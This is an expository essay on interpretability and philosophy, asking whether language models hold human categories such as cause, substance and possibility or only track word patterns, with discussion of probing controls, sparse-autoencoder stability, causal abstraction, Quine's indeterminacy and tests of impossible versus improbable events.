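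The argument uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. Observational questions ask what goes with what, interventional questions ask what would happen if someone changed something, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if things had been different. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data do not settle the answers to interventional questions without added causal assumptions.

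For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates for their size, presumably because rich countries have more of both. Zečević and colleagues simplify the case so that each variable is either high or low. Let wealth and two unrelated factors, A and B, each be present with probability one half, independently of one another. Chocolate consumption is high if wealth and A are present, and laureates are numerous if wealth and B are present. Every country with high consumption is then wealthy, so half of these countries have many laureates. But making a country eat more chocolate would not make it wealthy, so its chance of having many laureates would stay at one quarter:

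P(many laureates | consumption is high) = 1/2

P(many laureates | someone makes consumption high) = 1/4

If chocolate did produce laureates, the observed figures could be the same, but the second probability would also be one half. Someone with only the figures could not tell which answer was right.

Training on text can get around the theorem because text can include the missing assumptions. An encyclopedia, for example, can include the fact that wealth explains both chocolate and prizes. A model trained on such text can learn which answers go with which causal questions, though this is still a correlation, between statements. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the fact was in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error.

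The argument has three premises: that observation without assumptions cannot settle causal questions, that text contains statements of causal facts, and that models learn only correlations between those statements. The first two are hard to dispute. The third is the conjecture itself, and Zečević and colleagues concede that two of the three steps needed to prove it are infeasible or "fiendishly difficult" to check. They tested only the remaining step, whether models give the right answers. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45 per cent right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-3 also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but answered correctly once the prompt described this as what "most people say" and continued with "but in reality". The added words contain no information about weight, so this result fits the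 view that the model repeats patterns in text.

Zečević and colleagues define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. The best reply to them is that, on this definition, learning from text does not stop a model from being causal. Much of what anyone knows about causes also comes from other people. For example, most people who know that it gets colder higher up a mountain have not plotted temperature against altitude. This counts against the paper's further suggestion that learning from physical measurements is what people mean by understanding, and that reading an article lacks this.

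New cases may also support the reply. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and its training text is unlikely to have stated what a Quab causes. Its perfect score on the 20 questions is weaker evidence, because an earlier version of the paper was already online when OpenAI trained it. A defender of the conjecture could answer that text also contains the general rule that a cause of a cause is a cause. But applying a rule to unfamiliar cases is more than reciting facts, and Beckmann and Queloz would count it as a step towards principled understanding. Six questions are very few, however, and correct answers do not show how the model produced them. Researchers would have to look at its hidden states to find out whether it had learned a general representation of causes from statements about causes.

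### What the controls exclude

Wording is also a problem for tests that use hidden states, because a hidden state usually reveals which word the model is processing. A linear probe has enough weights to memorise labels for many words, and a probe that does so will do well on new sentences that contain those words.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use Hewitt and Liang's control for word memorisation. Each word gets a fixed random label, so "freezer" might always be A and "oven" always B. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones, so a probe that scored 0.90 on the real labels and 0.75 on the random ones would have a selectivity of 0.15. But this control does not rule out cues that many words share. If writers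 tend to describe impossible events in rare words, a probe that detects rarity will do better on the real labels than on the random ones.

Shuffling the labels checks the procedure. Each sentence gets a random label, so the same word can appear under both labels, and a probe should do no better than chance on new sentences. If it does better, there is probably a mistake, such as test sentences that also appear in the training set. Shuffling cannot detect whether a probe has memorised words, because it also breaks the link between words and labels.

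Researchers can test a direction they have found by comparing it with random directions. If a random direction separates the sentences equally well, or if erasing it does as much damage to the output, the researchers' direction is of no particular interest. But a direction that passes this test may still track wording.

A word-count classifier uses only how often each word occurs in a sentence, without the language model. If it matches the probe, vocabulary alone can explain the probe's success. Wang and colleagues used an even simpler baseline for a probe that predicted, from the beginning of a sentence, whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Always giving the more common answer scored 0.669, using only the last word before the verb scored 0.847, and the probe scored about 0.93. The last word alone was therefore enough to achieve about two thirds of the probe's improvement over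 always giving the more common answer.

### Repairing a confounded dataset

The most direct control is to write sentences in which the words give nothing away. Suppose an experimenter writes pairs such as "Someone boiled the soup in an oven" and "Someone boiled the soup in a freezer", always labelling the second sentence impossible. A probe scores 98 per cent on new pairs of this kind, but so does a word-count classifier, because "freezer" occurs only in impossible sentences. The experimenter can repair the dataset by adding a second verb:

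| | in an oven | in a freezer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone boiled the soup | possible | impossible |
| Someone froze the soup | impossible | possible |

Each word now occurs equally often under both labels, so a classifier that only adds up a score for each word cannot succeed. Let b, f, o and z be the scores for "boiled", "froze", "oven" and "freezer". The two possible sentences together score (b + o) + (f + z), which equals the total for the two impossible ones, (b + z) + (f + o). The classifier therefore cannot put both possible sentences above a threshold and both impossible ones below it. A linear probe that still succeeds must be using something the model computed from combinations of words.

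The features could still be tracking a pattern of wording, since "froze" and "freezer" often occur together in ordinary text and "froze" and "oven" rarely do. The experimenter would next need to compare possible events that people seldom describe, such as freezing soup in a snowdrift, with impossible events to which the model assigns the same probability. A subtler word pattern may always remain as an explanation, but it would have to be more elaborate after each improvement to the test.

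### Features for connectives, modals and nouns

Researchers can also search for features of wording directly. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for 145 linguistic phenomena in Llama-3.1-8B, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The English phenomena include count nouns, mass nouns, and epistemic and deontic modality. The Chinese ones include causality, causative constructions, modality and possibility. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 pairs of sentences that are as close in meaning as possible but differ in whether they contain the phenomenon, such as "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse".

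Jing and colleagues' method changes the wording and keeps the situation the same, so it selects features that respond to wording. A test for the categories needs to change the situation and keep the wording the same. Jing and colleagues found many features that respond to wording. For English phenomena in semantics, the selected features switched on in 76 per cent of the relevant cases when the phenomenon appeared, and off in 83 per cent when it disappeared. This supports the word-pattern view's claim that models have features for such forms, but it leaves open whether they also have features for the categories. Jing and colleagues report no separate figures for modal verbs or for count and mass nouns.

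They did try steering with features for causality. When they raised the features' activity, another model, GPT-4o, judged the output more causal than before in 32 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for randomly chosen features. When they switched the features off, it judged the output less causal in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 36 per cent for random features. With 50 trials, the second gap is about two trials. The definition of causality they gave GPT-4o also included the frequency of words such as "because" and "therefore", so features that only added connectives could have passed.

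Jing and colleagues also compared 24 phenomena that exist in both English and Chinese, and found that the two languages shared more features for meaning and use than for word forms and syntax. This result is harder to explain by features that track particular words, because the two languages have almost no written words in common. A shared feature could still track a function that words have in both languages, such as introducing a reason.

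### What prediction rewards during training

The word-pattern view is also a view about training, since it traces the features to the pressure to predict words. Wang and colleagues found a way to measure this pressure separately from what a probe can read. They compute the gradient g of the prediction penalty, which is the direction in which a small change to a hidden state would increase the penalty fastest. They then take the directions U that a probe uses to read some concept, and calculate how much of the gradient's squared length lies along them:

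π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

A random set of k directions in a space of d dimensions would get a share of k/d on average, so they calculate log₂(π / (k/d)). They subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random word labels and call the result Concept Energy. Suppose the chance level is 0.2 per cent, the concept's directions get 0.8 per cent and the random-label directions get 0.4 per cent. The Concept Energy is then 2 − 1 = 1, so the concept gets twice the share that memorised words get.

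Wang and colleagues measured this at 19 points in the training of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They examined five concepts about word statistics, four about syntax and three about meaning. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Its highest peak came before that rise for 8 and 7 concepts, respectively.

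The frequencies of words and word pairs were among the first concepts to gain energy in the larger model, from about the 16th training step, which fits the idea that models start with word patterns. But broad classes of noun and verb meaning also had positive energy through most of the later training, even after the subtraction for memorised words. Training to predict words therefore seems to favour some distinctions of meaning too. None of the 12 concepts was causality, modality or the difference between objects and stuff, so these three categories would need similar measurements.

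One result complicates both views. The models' predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger, and then moved away from them. Probes could still read word frequency from the hidden states long afterwards. A word pattern may therefore remain readable after the output stops following it, so finding one in the hidden states does not show that it affects the model's answers. Wang and colleagues likewise warn against treating Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

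### Categories that people learn from language

The contrast between having a category and tracking word patterns is less sharp if people also learn their categories from language. Benveniste thought that language supplies the basic layout of the properties people recognise in things. *Linguistic form, awareness and categorization* places his position very close to the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis that language shapes thought. But Benveniste ended his article more cautiously, writing that no type of language can by itself help or hinder the mind, and that the structure of Chinese does not stop Chinese thinkers from taking up quantum mechanics.

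The studies of children suggest that some of these categories depend on language more than others. Before they can talk, infants track objects better than stuff and respond to one square launching another, so these distinctions do not begin as word patterns, although names may refine them later. Language may matter more for possibility, because nobody observes an impossible event and adults probably learn much of what they believe about what is possible from what others tell them. A model that learned this category from text would therefore have learned it partly as people do.

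Proponents of the word-pattern view have to specify which patterns they mean. Researchers can test for single words, grammatical forms and frequent combinations, and rule them out one by one. But if a "pattern" can be any regularity in text, including one that is present exactly when the event described could not happen, the view no longer conflicts with the acquisition view.

People also use wording as a cue, but they can disregard it when it misleads them. Someone who reads "The soup might freeze in the oven" does not conclude from "might" that soup could freeze there. If a model's supposed feature for possibility responded to "might" in that sentence and not to the oven, it would be tracking the wording.

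## The view that no single mapping is correct

The indeterminacy view starts from the possibility that the acquisition view and a loose enough word-pattern view may describe the same feature in different terms. Its modest form holds that the evidence does not settle which human category, if any, a feature maps onto. Its strong form holds that no evidence could, because there is no fact about which mapping is correct.

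### Quine's rabbit

The strong form goes back to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who asked what a linguist could learn about an unknown language. A speaker points towards a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as its ears and legs, and a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's history. "Undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" therefore fit what the linguist saw just as well. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the argument in *Concept Alignment* to warn that a model can write fluent English without meaning by its words what people mean.

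The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A "yes" would seem to favour "rabbit", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist also has to translate the question. If the word for "same" means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who was talking about parts would say yes too. Quine argued that the linguist can always make such adjustments, so several complete translations will fit everything the speakers say and do.

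The three translations differ in ways that matter to the category of substance. A rabbit persists through change, a rabbit stage does not, and an undetached part belongs to something else. A linguist who cannot choose between them cannot tell whether the speakers are talking about substances. Researchers face the same problem with a feature that is active whenever a text mentions a rabbit. When a text describes a rabbit running into a hedge and coming out on the other side, a model may predict the next words correctly by representing either one lasting animal or a series of connected stages.

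Rane and colleagues conclude that we should judge mutual understanding by shared conceptual structure rather than by language use alone. Interpretability researchers can look for such structure in a model's hidden states, which the linguist cannot do with speakers. They might find that the model carries one state forward from sentence to sentence instead of building a new one each time. That would make "rabbit" the more natural reading, although a follower of Quine could answer that the lasting state stands for the whole series of rabbit stages.

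One reply to Quine is that words tend to refer to natural kinds. Rabbits have a great deal in common for biological reasons, whereas undetached rabbit parts, which include ears, livers and left halves, have much less in common. This is a good reason to reject "undetached rabbit part", but a weaker one to reject "rabbit stage", since rabbit stages resemble one another about as much as rabbits do. The reply also helps less with the categories themselves, because Aristotle and Kant disagreed about whether substance is a division in the world or a form of human thought.

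Another reply appeals to simplicity. If the linguist chooses "rabbit", the foreign word for "same" can be translated as "same", and the rest of the dictionary is shorter. However, "rabbit" is a short expression in English partly because English speakers talk about rabbits more than about rabbit stages. The reply works best with a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the translator's language. For a model, this measure might be the number of directions a researcher needs to describe what the model does.

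Finally, speakers learned "gavagai" through causal contact with rabbits. That contact rules out "fox" as a translation but not the other two, because anyone who meets a rabbit also meets its parts and one of its stages. Causal contact helps even less with modality, because impossible events never happen and so nobody learns the word "impossible" by encountering one.

### A tie between rarity and natural law

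Unlike Quine's, many disagreements about what a feature tracks are ones that a further test would settle. Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. One measures how rare an event is in text, and the other measures how clearly it violates a law of nature. A researcher trains a linear classifier on two sentences. Chilling a drink using ice lies at (0, 0) and has the label "possible", while chilling a drink using fire lies at (1, 1) and has the label "impossible". The classifier labels a sentence "impossible" if the weighted sum of its two numbers is above a threshold.

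Weights of (1, 0) use only rarity, and weights of (0, 1) use only violation of natural law. With a threshold of 0.5, both classify the training sentences perfectly. The difference vector is (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), which gives the sentences scores of 0 and 2, so its midpoint threshold is 1. The researcher then tries chilling a drink using snow, which is rare but lawful and lies at (1, 0):

| Weights | Threshold | Ice (0, 0) | Fire (1, 1) | Snow (1, 0) | Verdict on snow |
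|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | possible |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | undecided |

Adding the snow sentence to the training set with the label "possible" breaks the tie, because the rarity classifier now misclassifies a training sentence. The difference between the two class averages becomes (1, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 1), which puts snow on the correct side of the new midpoint threshold.

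Adding one sentence does not rule out every rival mapping. Weights of (0.4, 0.4) with a threshold of 0.5 also classify ice, snow and fire correctly, but they classify an event as impossible only if it is both rare and unlawful. "Pigs fly", a familiar phrase at (0, 1), would therefore count as possible. Adding that sentence with the label "impossible" rules out these weights. Weights of (0.2, 1) do as well as (0, 1) on all four sentences, but the two give different results for a rare event at (1, 0.4), which only partly seems to violate a law. As more well-chosen sentences are added, the remaining differences move towards borderline cases, on which people disagree too.

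All of these ties between mappings exist because the researcher doesn't yet know enough about the model. It either responds to rarity or it doesn't, and further testing could show which. The strong form of the indeterminacy view requires two mappings that agree on every sentence and every intervention, as Quine thought "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" would. Some such pairs are harmless. Nobody needs to know whether a feature tracks "impossible" or "necessarily not the case", because the two always apply together. The rabbit case is more troubling because people do distinguish a rabbit from its stages.

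There may also be no single human category to match. "Cause" covers both dependence and production, and a feature that tracked dependence would match only the first. Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by saying which notion they mean, so it is no reason to think the facts about the model are indeterminate.

### Any algorithm in any network

Interventions test what a model uses, not just what its hidden states contain, but they may not identify a single correct mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an important family of interventions can succeed for almost any hypothesis unless researchers restrict how they look for variables in the network.

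The method they examined, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm that has named variables. The researcher looks for parts of the hidden state that play the roles of these variables. To do this, they apply a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, which rewrites the hidden state h as a new list of numbers:

z = φ(h).

They assign some entries of z to a variable, replace them with the entries from another input, and convert the result z′ back into a hidden state:

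h′ = φ⁻¹(z′).

The network then finishes its computation from h′. The researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which they agree.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs must always give different hidden states, in every layer. Every layer must have some hidden state that leads to each possible output. The network must have enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps. The network must also solve the task. They consider these conditions reasonable in practice, though they note that the ones about hidden states and outputs can fail.

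The theorem holds because every input has its own hidden state, so a sufficiently complicated map can treat each one separately and send it wherever the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. Their main language task used short stories. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models that were randomly initialised and had learned nothing, at every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after full training,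 the two smallest sizes could not do the task.

Similarly, a researcher with a powerful enough map might find a variable for "impossible" in an untrained network. Linear maps were more discriminating, coming close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training. Their accuracy also roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear maps. A researcher who allows only linear maps has to assume that the model stores the category linearly, while one who allows any map will succeed even if the model doesn't represent the category at all.

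Testing on new cases is another way to constrain the search. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading their order. This is one reason to test a supposed direction for impossibility on unfamiliar subjects, even if interventions along it work well on the original sentences.

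### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Non-uniqueness also appears in networks small enough for researchers to check nearly every explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. Theirs had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, yet more than one explanation of how it computed the answer fit.

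Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then for interpretations of them. They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that were consistent with their activity. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

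As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that a researcher should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. This result is more encouraging for research on language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks and so might allow fewer rival explanations. But nobody has counted the explanations in a language model, and in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

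Whether the lack of a single correct mapping matters depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe systems using different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who only wants to predict when a model will call an event impossible can choose between rival explanations in the same way. But the choice matters to someone who wants to know whether the model has the human category, because one explanation might include a step that checks for impossibility while another predicts the same answers without one.

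Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposing view that a network contains one explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to match. They count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate states closely match the network's activity at each layer. This rules out an algorithm that reaches the right answers through different intermediate steps. It is less clear that researchers could use this criterion to choose between two interpretations that give different names to the same neural activity. Many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found differ in this way.

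### Features that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders learn features without being given categories to look for, but the features they learn depend partly on the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed, and counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared, compared with 42 per cent in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features appeared in only one. A feature for impossibility would therefore be more convincing if it also appeared in a second autoencoder trained with a different seed.

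Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a feature that makes sense to a researcher may not appear in another run. These figures come from a type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. The basic type, which penalises total activity, gave more stable features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the instability in more detail by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to track the surface form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of the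 automatic explanations of unstable features and in 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

Although the individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they spanned much the same subspace each time. Different autoencoders had apparently chosen different axes for the same region. The toy example has the same ambiguity. Rarity and violation of natural law are one pair of axes for the plane. Another pair, rotated by 45 degrees, is

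(1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

The first of these measures the sum of rarity and violation, and the second measures the difference between them. Rarity and violation together describe every point in the plane, but so do their sum and difference, and nothing in the plane itself makes one pair correct.

Some tests do not depend on the choice of axes. Erasing a subspace subtracts VVᵀh from the hidden state h, and VVᵀ is the same for any set of perpendicular, unit-length axes of that subspace. A researcher can therefore test whether the model's judgments of what is possible depend on anything in the subspace, without deciding what the axes mean. To test whether those judgments depend on information about rarity or about violations of natural law, the researcher would have to separate the two within the subspace.

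Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability arises in this way, and their percentages depend on how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature. But they have good evidence that a feature that reappears across seeds is more likely to reflect something the model learned. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic explanations of the features could still score well. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence on its own.

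The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent them with six features, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, and then a blue square activates only "blue square". Training favours the larger set if there is room for it, because fewer features are active at a time. Leask and colleagues found such combinations in practice, including a feature for Einstein that they broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger autoencoders also had features with no counterpart in smaller ones, so the smaller ones had missed some information.

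A small autoencoder might similarly have one feature for baking and another for impossible events, while a larger one has a feature for impossible baking and none for impossibility in general. Researchers using the two could then disagree about whether the model has a feature for the impossible. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. This is sensible for steering a model, but it doesn't settle which researcher is right. The researchers could instead check whether the features for impossible baking, impossible cooling and so on share a direction.

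### Whether everything a model knows is a feature

Some researchers have hoped to list all the features in a model and check them for danger. Paulo and Belrose, crediting the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, point out that this requires there to be a single objective way of dividing the model into features. The strong feature hypothesis goes further and holds that everything a model computes consists of operations on features, each of which is a direction with a meaning people can understand on its own.

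Plenty of evidence shows that models represent some things as directions, but it does not show that they represent everything that way. It is also hard to say what would count as a single meaning. For example, one could divide "dog" into breeds or treat it as part of "pet". Some features may make sense only as part of a larger process. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, but someone who saw only its inputs and outputs might never guess what the counter was for.

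A system can also know something without storing it as a separate item. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such tacit knowledge consists only in how the system is disposed to behave. A chess program may choose one move over another because thousands of simulated continuations went better, even though no part of the program contains a reason for the choice. Similarly, a model might reject impossible plans without having a feature for impossibility. It might reject one plan because of what it has learned about fire and another because of what it has learned about walls. It would then sort events much as people do, but a search for a single direction representing impossibility would fail.

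This possibility makes the acquisition view harder to test. If a model can have a category without a corresponding feature, defenders of the view need to say what else in the model would count as having the category. One answer is that the model's separate mechanisms should together support the inferences people draw from the category.

### New words and separate worlds

Researchers may find a stable feature that the model uses but that fits no human category. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that people may need new words for the concepts machines use. Suppose a feature were active for improbable and impossible events but not for inconceivable ones. "Improbable" and "impossible" would each describe only part of what it tracked, so researchers could introduce a new word, with examples, instead of choosing between them.

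Quine's linguist could do the same by learning to use "gavagai" as the speakers do, without choosing an English translation. This may be enough to predict what the speakers will say, but it does not settle whether they have the concept of a rabbit, and the linguist faces that question again when trying to explain the word in English. Likewise, new words are most useful when a feature sorts cases differently from every human category, and do not help when it sorts cases exactly as people do but might represent them differently.

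In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi gives a more general reason to expect a mismatch. Drawing on Kant, she argues that a language model combines its representations into a coherent whole, "a representational world within", instead of referring to the world that people live in. She holds that this combining, which Kant calls synthesis, does not require a conscious self, because the unity it produces can belong to a structure. She also rejects the idea that Kant's categories have counterparts in computer operations. Her account therefore predicts that a model's distinctions will fit together with one another, whether or not they match human ones, but it does not predict features for substance, cause or possibility.

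The media theorist Shane Denson objected with an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A conceptual scheme, in Davidson's sense, is a way of organising experience, and some philosophers have thought that two schemes could be so different that nobody could translate between them. Davidson denied that this makes sense, because one must already understand part of a language to recognise it as a language. Denson applied this to a model's false statements, known as hallucinations. He argued that they count as errors only if they concern the world that people share, so a model cannot have a world entirely its own.

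Fazi replies that the error exists only from the human point of view. The model continues a text according to the patterns it has learned, and people then compare the result with the facts. People and models exchange tokens but may not share the tokens' meanings. She adds that Davidson misread the philosophers he criticised. One of them, Thomas Kuhn, came to think that translation fails for particular groups of terms, not whole languages. Rane and colleagues give the example of "motion", which Aristotle's followers, unlike Newton's, also used for changes of quality. The two groups could hardly have debated motion productively, but a modern reader can learn what each meant.

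The local version of Fazi's position is more useful here because researchers can test it one category at a time. A model's representations might separate possible from impossible events roughly where people do, but contain nothing that matches the distinction between objects and stuff. If a model's world had nothing in common with the human one, a probe trained on human labels would probably fail on sentences about an unfamiliar subject. Even if the probe succeeded, that would not show that the model refers to anything outside its text, so this part of the dispute between Fazi and Denson would remain.

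### Four questions that divide the views

The three views predict different answers to four questions that experimenters can ask about any proposed feature. For the indeterminacy view, the table lists the results one would expect if several mappings were equally good.

| Question | Acquisition view | Word-pattern view | Indeterminacy view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: does the feature work on new subjects with different vocabulary? | Yes | Only where similar cues in the wording are present | Several rival features do so equally well |
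| Independence: does it still separate sentences that the model finds equally probable? | Yes | No, unless it tracks some other cue in the wording | Rival features pass equally well |
| Use: does changing it alter the model's answers and inferences as the category predicts? | Yes | Only where the category and the wording go together | Rival mappings predict the same changes |
| Uniqueness: do separate searches arrive at the same feature or subspace? | Yes | Possibly, if they find the same cue | No, and nothing favours one result over another |

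Testing whether a direction transfers to other subjects, and whether it is independent of sentence probability, mainly separates the acquisition view from the word-pattern view. Neither test is enough alone. A direction that tracks rare wording could transfer from baking to cooling, because impossible events in both subjects are rare in text. A direction could also separate possible from impossible events in equally probable sentences about baking by relying on the word "freezer", and then fail on other subjects.

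Researchers also need to ask whether the model uses a feature, because a feature can pass both of these tests without affecting the model's output. Given the results on alignment maps, the intervention should be simple and should work on cases the researcher did not use to find it. Otherwise, the researcher may have built the desired behaviour into the map.

Uniqueness is the hardest to establish, because finding one good feature does not show how many others would have done as well. A researcher would have to look for a second feature that sorts the original sentences equally well, then find a sentence on which the two disagree, such as the one about snow in the toy example. If the model's behaviour favours one of them, the tie was due to ignorance. If no sentence or intervention ever separates them, the strong form of the indeterminacy view may be right about that feature, but only if people's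 own category distinguishes between them.

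## Whether models separate the impossible from the unlikely

Every language model already assigns a probability to any sentence, and the first tests of modality simply used that number. A model computes it by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

P(sentence) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Researchers usually score a sentence by adding the logarithms of its word probabilities, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities. In 2023, Kauf and colleagues used this method to score pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the sentence describing the more plausible event.

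### Why a low probability does not mean an impossible event

The probability of a sentence depends on more than the event it describes. Adding "on Tuesday" to a sentence lowers its probability without making the event less possible, and so does replacing "drink" with "beverage". Minimal pairs remove most of these effects because the two sentences differ in only one place, but the words in that place can still affect the probability for reasons unrelated to whether the event is possible.

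A traveler could fund scientific research, but a microscope could not. Because "microscope" is associated with research, however, a model may well give it a higher probability than "traveler" after "The scientific research was funded by the". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "microscope" a probability of 0.0004 and "traveler" 0.0001. The microscope sentence is then four times as probable, even though it makes no sense. Lepori and colleagues found that probability scores are systematically misleading for pairs of this kind. Michaelov and colleagues used such pairs in a 2025 paper whose title states that pretrained models "cannot reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events".

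Text is also a distorted record of what happens. People write about unlikely events disproportionately often, and they write a lot about dragons and wizards.

Even if a model estimated the probability of every event perfectly, those estimates would not determine which events are possible. In a raffle with ten million tickets, any ticket can win, though each has only a one in ten million chance. No threshold on probability separates such events from impossible ones. People also distinguish among events they consider impossible. For instance, they judge it harder to conjure a frog out of nothing than to teleport one, and they seem to base this on how severely each spell violates their intuitive physics.

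Probability is still a rough guide to a sentence's modal category. In 2025, Jennifer Hu, who also worked on the Lepori study, and two colleagues published a dataset covering all four categories. They found that surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, tends to rise from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable sentences. They estimated that sentences from the four categories are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so frequency alone would not produce this order. The results left open whether models also have internal features that distinguish the categories more reliably than their output probabilities do.

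### Vectors built from one kind of violation and tested on others

Lepori and colleagues built their difference vectors from Hu's sentences. The impossible sentences violate physical laws, such as baking a cake in a freezer, and the inconceivable ones use an abstract noun where the verb requires something concrete, such as baking a cake in a sigh. A vector built from these sentences might have picked up something narrower than impossibility, such as unsuitable kitchen equipment. They therefore tested whether the vectors also worked on three datasets by other researchers: Goulding and colleagues (2024), Vega-Mendoza and colleagues (2021), and Kauf and colleagues (2023).

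| Dataset | Categories | Example of a new violation | Control on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulding | probable, improbable, impossible | "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings" | none |
| Vega-Mendoza | probable, improbable, inconceivable | "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" | the senseless sentence has the word that suits the topic better |
| Kauf | probable, improbable, inconceivable | "The laptop bought the teacher" | both sentences have the same words in a different order |

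They chose the layer for each vector using only Hu's sentences, so they did not tune the vectors to the new datasets. They tested eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in the new datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. The vectors also beat random directions and the directions along which hidden states vary most in Wikipedia articles.

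The pairs that control for wording are the most informative. A classifier that only counts words cannot distinguish a teacher buying a laptop from a laptop buying a teacher, but the difference vectors and sentence probability both could. On the microscope pairs, sentence probability failed while the difference vectors still worked. The vectors therefore track something other than word choice or sentence probability in these sentences. The main directions of variation in ordinary text also did well on the microscope pairs, so success on those pairs alone does not require a specifically modal direction, but only the difference vectors succeeded on both kinds of pair.

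This evidence is weaker for the impossible than for the inconceivable. The two datasets that control for wording contain senseless sentences but no physically impossible ones. Goulding's, the only new dataset with impossible events, does not control for wording in its pairs. None of the three contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so none could test the vector between those two categories on a new kind of violation.

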